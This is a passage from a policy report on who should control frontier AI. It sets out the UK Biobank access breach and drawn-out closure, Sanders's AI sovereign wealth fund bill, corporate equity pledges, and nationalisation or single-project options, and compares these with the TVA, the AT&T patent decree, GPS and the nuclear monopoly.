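The following month an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected the listings. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings, most of them for consultancy or for statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer volunteers' records, and one of those described data on all 500,000 people. In two of the three cases, the research institution said that someone outside the approved project had used a colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank could not fully explain the third. It believes that nobody bought the data, but it could verify little of what the institutions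 told it. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain an extract linked to one of the listings.

Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible. On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, cutting off analyses that were still running. In mid-November it was still waiting for government approval to reopen, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's invitation to a users' meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), mentions a staged reopening. Under the plan in UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers cannot download any results at first. Staff will then check a limited number by hand until the automatic system is ready. Because a few people broke the rules, thousands of other researchers lost access for more than six months.

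UK Biobank could close its platform in a morning, but doing so could not remove the copies that researchers had already downloaded. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their data after their contracts ended. Journals often ask researchers to publish their computer code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded volunteers' data along with it. UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub in the second half of 2025, The Next Web reports, and one exposed file listed hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

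Removing names from UK Biobank health data did not make it anonymous. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* reports that The Guardian, with a volunteer's consent, found the volunteer's record using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank says it knows of nobody who has been identified without their cooperation, but someone who identified a volunteer in secret would have no reason to report it.

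AI adds another way for the data to get out. The Oversight Committee warns that if researchers train a model on volunteers' records, someone might later prompt it to reproduce them. A check designed to look for tables of patients could miss medical records contained in a model's weights. In 2025 the NIH told users of its controlled data not to share generative models trained on that data. So researchers may not be able to publish a model trained on controlled data.

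### From data to models

The Landsat study is the best evidence here for low prices and free sharing, although it doesn't isolate the effect of a price of exactly zero. Williams's study is good evidence against restrictive licences, even short-lived ones. Both suggest that a developer who keeps a model's weights private prevents some useful research. Neither gives a figure that applies to AI models, partly because outsiders can already do a lot with a closed model through hosted access.

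UK Biobank's experience with conditional access shows that conditions are much easier to enforce on a platform than on downloaded copies, and that the platform's operator needs to check what data users take out as well as who gets access. Nobody has compared the research the conditions prevented with the harm they avoided, so it is unclear whether they were worth imposing. For AI models, hosted access is the closest equivalent to the platform, and an open-weight release with a licence is the closest equivalent to the old downloads. A developer that publishes weights has even less control than UK Biobank had, since it doesn't know who holds the copies and has no contract that requires anyone to delete them.

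The conditions on health data also protect the people whose records are in the database. These people can give or refuse consent, and the keeper can remove their names. Neither precaution would help people who have no connection with a dangerous model's training data, but the model can still harm them.

Unlike a dataset, a model can carry out tasks as well as provide information. A satellite image can show an attacker where a power station is, but the attacker still needs the skill to break into its computers. A capable model connected to ordinary software tools can attempt the break-in itself. It can also write and test a program for a scientist who doesn't know how to code. Free access to models could therefore bring larger benefits than free access to data did, but also harms that the studies of genes and satellite images did not measure.

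## How could the public own frontier models?

Public ownership could take four forms. A government could hold shares without votes, or shares with votes and seats on the board. It could nationalise a whole developer. Or it could set up a new laboratory, alone or with other states.

| Form | Who decides on training and release | Who decides on safety, within the law | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|---|
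| Shares without votes | The company's managers and private directors | The same people | Public and private shareholders, in proportion |
| Shares with votes and board seats | A board that includes public directors | The same board | Public and private shareholders, in proportion |
| Full nationalisation | A minister, an agency or a board the state appoints | The same body | The treasury, which also bears the losses |
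| New public laboratory | The founding state or a council of member states | The laboratory, under its founders' rules | The founders, if the laboratory charges for anything |

If the state sets up a new laboratory, existing companies can keep training frontier models unless a law stops them. A state can also have some control over a company without receiving income from it. In 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions, as CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

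### Half of every large AI company

The most detailed proposal for voting shares is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns, and give it half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. AI sales include income from data centres, AI chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. A cloud company that sells access to such a model also counts, even if it trained nothing itself. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI, so Google would have to split its models from its search engine.

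The companies would pay the tax in new shares. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains in *An End to AI Competition?* that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Nobody would pay for the new shares, so the company would be worth the same as before and each old share would be worth half as much. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including those with extra votes that some founders use to keep control.

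A company would have to give the fund a matching share for every share it issued later, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half of it, and new investors put in $20 billion. The company is then worth $220 billion, of which the fund owns $110 billion and the new investors own $20 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $90 billion, down from $100 billion, so half of the money raised has in effect gone to the fund. The same rule applies to shares that a company gives its staff. Frontier developers depend heavily on issuing shares to both investors and staff, so they would have a strong reason to borrow instead. The threshold creates another problem, because a start-up whose AI sales grew from $199 million to $201 million would owe half its stock.

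A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has narrowed protections of this kind since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss them for other reasons.

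The commission would send representatives to each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a decision that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone. Similarly, on an evenly split board, the public directors could refuse to approve a new data centre but would need at least one private director's vote to order a safety measure.

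### Checking the $1,000

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 each for about 343 million people, before the fund's running costs.

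Finding $350 billion in cash would be harder. The bill bars any payout that would require selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. All S&P 500 companies combined paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. The first payments would probably be far below $1,000 and would come mostly from profitable chip and cloud businesses.

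A $7 trillion fund also implies AI businesses worth $14 trillion, far more than the frontier developers alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $1 trillion each, half of each would make a $1 trillion fund, and 5% of that is about $150 a person. The estimate uses share prices from before the tax, but investors would pay less for companies whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit.

Even once the fund had cash, nobody would be entitled to a payment. Congress would decide each year whether to spend the money on direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. The fund would bear half of any fall in the AI companies' value, although the press release says that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall would still affect people who had come to rely on the payments.

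A better argument for the fund is that it would act as insurance. If AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, their dividends should rise as wages fall. However, taxes could provide the same insurance. In an essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests paying for long-term income support through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. If the fund never sells its shares, its only income is dividends, and Congress could raise that money through a tax. The shares also carry votes, so the case for ownership depends mainly on whether public votes would improve the companies' decisions.

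The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action in August. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill. In December 2026 Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. He plans to reintroduce a different bill in 2027, one that would pause the development of advanced AI, as HotNews.ro reports in *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

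### Smaller stakes

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American public funds. Moon (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Applied to the same $14 trillion of companies, the plan would create a $700 billion fund, and a 5% payout would give each American about $100 a year. If only OpenAI and Anthropic took part, each valued at $1 trillion, the payment would be about $15. A 5% holder has little influence over a board, even with voting shares, so Altman's plan would not give the public the power Sanders wants it to have to refuse harmful developments outright.

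The US government already owns part of a major chipmaker. In August 2025 it agreed to provide Intel with up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of the company. The shares have votes, but Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters, so the stake works much like shares without votes. Sanders's fund, by contrast, would pay nothing for its stake.

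The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, including Intel, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News. Trump has also talked about stakes in AI developers, telling reporters in June 2026 of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". Vice-President Vance said Trump supported the idea, according to Tom's Hardware in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The worry is reasonable, since a government knows about its own export rules and purchases before other investors do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a government stake by early December.

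Sanders cites the funds of Alaska and Norway as models. Alaska's fund, which began with the state's oil revenue, holds more than $89 billion. Its yearly payment to each resident fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings. Five per cent of the fund would come to about $6,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. Residents get much less because Alaska's politicians spend most of the fund's yearly contribution on public services, and Congress could do the same with an AI fund.

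Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that both funds invest income from resources the government already owned or controlled. Sanders's fund would take half of what private investors own, and they would probably challenge it in court as a seizure without compensation. The idea that AI is also a public resource rests on the collective-knowledge argument, which supports giving the public a share of the income better than it supports giving it votes. Norway's fund also spreads its money over thousands of companies, all outside Norway, and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them, whereas Sanders's fund would depend on one domestic industry.

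### Anthropic's fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the value quadrupled, the fund could hold 11% or 17%, depending on whether each 50% increase is measured from the previous step or from the baseline. The company had not yet disclosed the baseline, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

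The fund might give money to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. But the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the public owns none of its shares, has no right to its income, and can't vote on who benefits. The fund also wouldn't give anyone a new say over Claude, because American corporate law generally prevents a company from voting shares in itself through a subsidiary. It is corporate philanthropy, possibly on a very large scale. About 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, including those covered by the founders' promise to donate 80% of their own equity and by a scheme that matches staff donations.

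Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He promised every child in America one share of his own company, SpaceX, worth about $146 at the time, according to The National. Shares given to individuals are private property, even if millions of people receive them. Giving them out would spread the income more widely, but the recipients would have little control because small shareholders rarely act together.

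### Nationalising companies that fail

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should fully nationalise the two companies if investors abandon them. They doubt that the companies will ever make a lasting profit, because their models date quickly and compete with similar ones that are free, but they favour a takeover because many people still find the products useful.

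One proposal would split each frontier AI company in two. A research laboratory would develop new models under the supervision of Congress, like the national laboratories that the US government funds. A computing utility would run the models for customers, with local or regional owners and regulated prices, like a water or electricity company. The public-goods argument is stronger for the laboratory than for the utility, because companies already compete to run open-weight models.

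If the government waits for a company to fail before taking it over, the objection that a takeover would scare off investors mostly doesn't apply, because they would already have lost most of their money. The government would need separate funding for the takeover, because Bernie Sanders's bill forbids using the sovereign wealth fund to rescue AI companies.

If free models are nearly as good as the companies' models, the government could run one of those and let the companies close. Schneier and Sanders could reply that the research staff are the main thing worth saving. But they also want to bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects leave. Google and Meta would still be hiring, so the researchers might leave, and the government might be left with only the companies' offices and debts.

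Their plan also applies only if AI disappoints investors. People who fear that AI will soon become extremely powerful would expect the companies to succeed, in which case the plan would never take effect.

### A single project

Public laboratories could also replace the competition between companies. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay for equipment that none would build alone, and each has one vote on its council. CERN publishes its results and does no military work. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory for trustworthy AI that would cost tens of billions of euros and operate alongside private developers.

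*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else. This goes much further than a CERN for AI, because it would give governments a monopoly on the most advanced models rather than another source of models. Most of MAGIC's effect on safety would come from the ban.

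Supporters of a single project hope it would reduce racing. Two competing companies may both want another month to test their models, but each fears that the other will release first. A common owner could tell both to wait. Sanders's bill would make this difficult, because it forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. The commission might argue that a joint delay is a safety measure, but release dates are a large part of that competition.

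An American owner would also have no say over Moonshot. If Raschka's estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is right, a merged American project could pause for about three months before Chinese developers caught up. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, write that merging the Western projects would end the race between them but could alarm China and intensify the race with it. They find the overall effect very unclear and lean towards keeping several projects, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power.

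They are also unsure about security. A government can vet staff, use classified buildings and bring in its intelligence services, and one project has fewer sites to defend than five projects would. But one project is also a more attractive target, and a single theft could take everything. State control doesn't guarantee security, and in 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A government can also impose security rules on private developers, or help them defend against attacks, without owning them.

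Tight security would conflict with the openness that Schneier and Sanders hope for, because a national laboratory could not publish its weights while guarding them against foreign spies. It could publish its safety findings and accounts, but outsiders would have to trust its claims about the model itself.

### The state as owner

Private companies now make decisions that could affect everyone, and voters have no direct way to influence those decisions. Sanders's commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter, but its members would be several steps away from the voters, and people outside the United States would have no say. An international laboratory would represent more of those people, but its members would have to agree before it could act.

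A government can stop a dangerous release without owning shares in the developer. The US government reportedly had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn although it owned no part of Anthropic. Public directors would learn about a risky training run earlier than an outside regulator would, but a law could give inspectors the same information.

How well public control works also depends on the government exercising it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that AI could do much of this work instead. Private ownership carries a similar danger, since a company's leaders could misuse a powerful model. But when companies and the state are separate, each can resist the other. Full nationalisation and a single state project remove that check, while a minority stake mostly leaves it in place.

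Politicians can start to direct a company before the government owns any of it. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and days later announced that the company had agreed to give the government a 10% stake. The American Action Forum warns that suppliers to partly government-owned AI companies would compete for the White House's favour instead of offering the best product. Private directors might also change their votes for fear of retaliation.

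The forum's other main objection is that government representatives with the same goals on every board would weaken competition. It says that common ownership of competitors is generally illegal, but this overstates the law, since investment funds routinely own shares in rival companies. The Clayton Act more narrowly forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors. The forum is right, though, that representatives with identical instructions may vote alike without any agreement. People who want AI companies to race less want this weaker competition. Customers would face higher prices and slower improvement, so it is worth having only if the delays prevent serious harm.

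DeHaven's main objection is that a government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. It also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute or subsidise them. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by a tenth, or $700 billion, the planned payments would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payments sooner than an accident the rule had prevented. Non-voting shares create the same conflict and add no control over safety, so they are the weakest form of ownership for anyone mainly concerned with safety.

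Evidence from other industries supports the objection. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how public and private operators, such as power plants and water utilities, complied with American clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public operators broke the rules more often and were less likely to be punished. Towns and cities owned many of them, and they have no shareholders to pay and often little money for repairs, so the result may not fully apply to a rich AI company.

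Separating the regulator from the fund would reduce the conflict of interest. Congress made a similar split for nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. But a separate AI regulator would still answer to a Congress and a president who wanted the fund to do well. Norway largely avoids the conflict because its fund buys only foreign shares, so other governments regulate the companies it invests in. The United States could not copy that arrangement, because the leading closed developers are American.

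## What do earlier public infrastructure regimes show?

The United States has tried public provision, forced sharing and state monopoly in other industries. In 1933 Congress set up a public company to develop a poor farming region. In 1956 a court order made the telephone monopoly AT&T share its patents. The American military runs a satellite navigation service that anyone can use, and from 1946 to 1954 the government kept nuclear technology almost entirely to itself. Economists have measured the effects of the public company and the patent order. The evidence on satellite navigation and nuclear technology is mostly historical, and it covers how the rules worked but not how much difference they made.

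### A public power company

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned corporation. Its original region covered 163 counties, including nearly all of Tennessee. About six in ten of the region's workers farmed. The TVA built dams, roads and a 650-mile shipping canal, and it sold electricity at reduced rates, mainly to town utilities and cooperatives inside the region. In the early 1950s the federal subsidy was worth about a tenth of an average household's income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to pay for itself, and the subsidy soon fell to almost nothing.

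Poor regions were already catching up with rich ones, so comparing the valley before and after 1933 would give the TVA too much credit. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, instead compared the TVA's counties with the rest of the country, the rest of the South, and 828 counties in six of the other regions for which Congress had considered similar authorities. The bills for those authorities had failed largely because of infighting in Washington. Kline and Moretti adjusted for 38 characteristics from 1920 and 1930, such as wages and literacy. As a check, they ran the same comparison for 1900 to 1940, before most of the federal money arrived, and found no significant differences.

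Between 1940 and 1960, farm employment in the valley grew about 12 percentage points faster per decade than in the proposed regions, and factory employment about 10 points faster. After the subsidies ended, the valley lost its gains in farm jobs, but factory employment kept growing about 3 points faster per decade until 2000. Factory wages hardly changed, but families earned more because factories paid better than farms.

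Some of those factories would otherwise have opened elsewhere, so Kline and Moretti built a model of the national economy to estimate the net effect. Factories become more productive when they are close to other factories, but they estimate that the regions that lost factories lost as much of this benefit as the valley gained. The net gain came from the direct effect of the dams, roads and canal, which raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%. They put the long-run benefits at $23.8 billion to $36.5 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion. These totals depend on assumptions about the labour market that nobody can verify.

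Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, found that the TVA had little impact on growth in the South, and attributed this to the contracts it signed to expand. This result is fairly easy to reconcile with Kline and Moretti's. They point out that an earlier version of Kitchens's study compared counties near the dams with others in the same state, which isolates the effect of the electricity, while their own study measures the effect of everything the TVA did. The TVA's roads and canal may therefore have contributed more to growth than its electricity.

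The TVA study suggests that a government building a public computing centre for AI should count as a benefit only what people can do with the centre that they could not have done otherwise. Companies will probably move close to the centre, and politicians will be tempted to count all of them as a benefit. A public model may not let people do much that they could not already do. The TVA brought infrastructure to a region that had little of it, whereas a public model would compete with several paid services and with free open-weight models.

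Dams also last for decades. Congress could stop subsidising the TVA after 26 years because the region still had its dams and its customers could pay to maintain them. A public AI laboratory that lost its funding would have an outdated model within months.

### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up AT&T, whose group of companies was known as the Bell System. AT&T's local telephone companies bought equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against a break-up. In January 1956 the case ended without a trial in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order.

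The decree left AT&T intact but barred it from any business other than telecommunications. AT&T also had to license its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except three large companies that already had agreements with it. It could charge reasonable fees for later patents. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Over five years, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more because of the decree. The increase began in 1955, the year after AT&T offered in the negotiations to license all its patents for reasonable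 fees, and faded around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, while large and old companies increased theirs by only about 6%. AT&T had previously charged 1% to 6% of the sales price, which few companies would have found ruinous. Small companies probably gained more from no longer having to negotiate with AT&T.

The decree had no measurable effect in telecommunications, the industry that the lawsuit was about, which accounted for about 42% of the patents. AT&T's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors who could now use Bell's inventions had almost nobody to sell to.

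Other manufacturers eventually entered the market by a different route. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, began to let customers connect their own equipment to the network. By 1975 it had set up a register, and once a device had passed tests of its compatibility with the network, customers could buy it from any maker and plug it in. According to Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, the FCC found that the market for such equipment had become intensely competitive. The FCC was judging its own policy, but its finding fits the explanation that lack of access to customers had kept other manufacturers out.

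An AI developer can hold the same kind of power. Google makes models and also controls the Android operating system and the leading search engine. If a court made Google publish the weights of its Gemini models, a start-up could build medical software with them, but a competing assistant would still struggle to reach people whose phones came with Google's assistant. A rule on which assistants a phone must offer might help that competitor more than access to the weights would.

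Forced sharing would also work differently for weights than for patents. Patents are already public, so the decree only removed the need for permission and payment, and a company still had to work out how to manufacture the product. Weights are secret, so a court would have to order the developer to hand over the file. Anyone with enough chips could then use it immediately, which would make the sharing more valuable but also make misuse easier.

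AT&T could afford to give its patents away because regulators let it charge telephone customers enough to cover its costs and earn a return. Watzinger and colleagues think this is why Bell's own follow-on inventions fell only slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic have no guaranteed income. A court could reduce the damage to them by copying the decree's distinction between old and new patents and ordering the release only of models they have already replaced. Investors would still expect to earn less, but the developers could charge for each model while it was new.

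### A deliberately blurred signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver uses the time each signal took to arrive to calculate its distance from that satellite, and with four satellites it can work out its own position. Anyone can build a receiver, including an enemy who wants to guide a missile. The military therefore deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a policy called Selective Availability. Leick explains in *SA Discontinued* that the operators altered the satellites' orbit data and made their clocks fluctuate. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of a hundred billionths of a second makes the calculated distance wrong by 30 metres.

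President Clinton ended the policy at midnight on 1 May 2000. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presented the decision as a way to give civilian and commercial users more benefit from government investment in science. Civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to 10 metres or better, as the aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported. Users did not have to buy new receivers because the error had been in the signal.

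Lopez noted that the Defense Department also kept permission to degrade the signal again in particular regions. A receiver needs a fresh signal for every reading, so the operator can change the quality of the service at any time. A developer has similar control over a model it hosts, but not over a downloaded copy, which needs no further contact with the developer.

This control leaves users uncertain about future service. Civilian users of GPS worried for years that the blurring might return. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made Clinton's decision permanent, according to the official page *Selective Availability*. A hospital that builds its work around a hosted model likewise has good reason to worry that the model will be withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was. A developer or government could reassure such customers by committing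 to notice periods and narrow grounds for withdrawal.

GPS supports starting with a restricted service and relaxing the restrictions later. But the military could restrict accuracy only because civilians had few alternatives. Europe, China and Russia now have their own satellite navigation systems, and most new phones can use several of them, so reducing GPS accuracy today would achieve much less. Restricting one hosted model would likewise achieve little if a comparable model is available elsewhere. A free AI service would also cost far more per user than GPS, whose satellites broadcast the same signal however many receivers use it.

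### A government monopoly on the atom

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors, under government control. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the army's wartime programme. According to the law review article *Nuclear Power*, the government owned all such material, including any that did not yet exist. In an early example of gated release, the Act provided that the government would share information about industrial uses, on a reciprocal basis, as soon as it had enforceable safeguards against destructive uses.

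Other countries soon built the atomic bomb despite the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the wartime programme, and Britain followed in 1952. A national monopoly on frontier models would have the same two weaknesses, since foreign developers could keep building their own models and spies could steal the weights.

By the early 1950s, critics complained that the law kept private companies out, overemphasized military uses and created needless secrecy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The 1954 Act let companies own nuclear facilities and use fissionable material, although the government legally owned the material until 1964. This was not enough to create an industry, because insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident. In 1957, Congress therefore limited the companies' liability.

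The 1954 Act also made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. These jobs conflicted because each new safety rule made reactors more expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in *Our History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the NRC and research and development to a separate agency.

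It is hard to say whether the split made reactors safer, because the technology, the rules and public opinion all changed during the same decade. The worst accident at an American nuclear power station, Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, five years after the split. The case for separation therefore rests on the conflict of interest. A government that trains its own frontier model would recreate that conflict if the agency that trained the model also decided whether it was safe to release.

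The 1946 nuclear monopoly is a poor template for controlling AI, for three reasons. First, uranium is heavy, scarce and hard to enrich, and inspectors can weigh it, whereas a thief can copy an AI model's weights without removing the original. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Second, civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology, because most reactors run on uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb. An AI model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding ways to break into it. Third, the government already owned the whole nuclear programme in 1946, and private companies worked only as its contractors. Today it would have to take frontier models from the companies that built them.

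### Rules for a public utility

Governments can also regulate a privately owned company as a public utility, as American states do with many electricity companies. The company must serve everyone in its area, offer similar customers the same terms, and get a regulator's approval for its prices. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal want to apply rules from this tradition to AI. They would require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers without favouritism. They would also consider banning companies from owning several stages of the supply chain, as railways were once banned from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried.

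They explain that lawmakers used such rules in industries with large economies of scale or network effects, where one or a few companies were likely to dominate. The table compares a local electricity grid with frontier models on the conditions that make full utility regulation worthwhile.

| Condition | Local electricity grid | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier can serve everyone most cheaply | Yes, a second set of wires would be wasteful | Doubtful, since several developers compete |
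| Customers cannot switch | Yes | Partly; switching is easy for simple uses and harder for software built around one model |
| The product changes slowly | Yes | No |
| People cannot do without it | Yes | Not yet for most people |

The case is stronger for the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and for large cloud services than for models.

Approving prices would be especially difficult. Regulators usually let a utility collect its running costs, a yearly share of what its equipment cost, and a fair return on the money still invested. If a dam costs $1.8 billion and lasts 50 years, customers repay $36 million of that each year. They would have to repay the full amount within six months for a model that cost the same but was out of date by then. If the regulator expected the model to last a year, it would set the price too low, and the developer would still be $900 million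 short when a better model appeared. American regulators often need most of a year to approve a new electricity price, and by then Moonshot would have replaced Kimi K3.

Legal definitions become outdated too. The 1956 decree confined AT&T to services whose charges were regulated under the communications law. In 1980 the FCC decided that telephones and other equipment on customers' premises should no longer be part of the regulated charge. The Justice Department argued that the decree then barred AT&T from selling this equipment, while the FCC wanted the company to keep competing through a separate subsidiary. AT&T risked violating one order by obeying the other, so it asked Biunno to rule on what the decree meant. The decree's categories took about 25 years to stop fitting the telephone business, and a legal definition of a frontier model could become outdated much sooner.

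A duty to offer equal terms, unlike a duty to serve everyone, would be compatible with the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic apply before they give customers their strongest cybersecurity tools. An electricity company may refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring if it applies the same standard to every house. Likewise, a regulator could require developers to publish their criteria for access and apply them to every applicant, including competitors. This would work without approved prices or a monopoly supplier, and security researchers who were refused access could appeal to the regulator.

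## What have publicly funded models achieved?

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, define a public option as AI resources that a government creates and runs directly while private ones continue to exist. Public libraries operate alongside bookshops in much the same way. A government can offer a public option instead of regulating private AI services, and it doesn't need to own any part of a private laboratory to do so. A public option puts pressure on companies by giving their customers an alternative, so it has to be good enough for customers to want to switch.

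Most publicly funded projects don't go this far. They publish a model and leave others to run it.

### Degrees of publicness

*White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out a six-level scale for projects. The scale is based on whether anyone can use and inspect a project, whether it serves a public purpose, and whether the public governs, funds or produces it.

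| Level | Type of project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares a component | PyTorch, software for training models that Meta released |
| 2 | A company runs a platform with a public purpose | Hugging Face |
| 3 | Public computing power | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public datasets and tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open model trained on a company's computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle |
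| 6 | Public data, model and computers | Spain's ALIA |

The scale helps show where a project depends on a company. OLMo ranks below ALIA because Ai2 trained it on Google's computers. But ALIA's supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, so even a level 6 project can depend on private suppliers. The scale is also a poor guide to quality, since a model could reach level 6 without being very good.

The white paper proposes that governments reserve time on public supercomputers for fully open models and university research, and coordinate across borders. They would also pay for free datasets designed for particular purposes, especially in languages with little training text. Sensitive data would be shared under collectively agreed rules. Governments would support one "capstone" model, as close to the frontier as possible, and many small models for specific tasks.

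The data plan is the easiest to carry out because it depends least on scarce chips. The capstone model is much harder to build. Sieker and colleagues say public AI should not try to compete with commercial systems, but a model close to the frontier would need something like a commercial budget. They leave each country to work out the economics.

### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Switzerland's national model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team also published its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that reproduce its training data. Featherless' *Apertus-v1.5-70B* (2026) lists the current version's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use without the revenue limits in Moonshot's licence.

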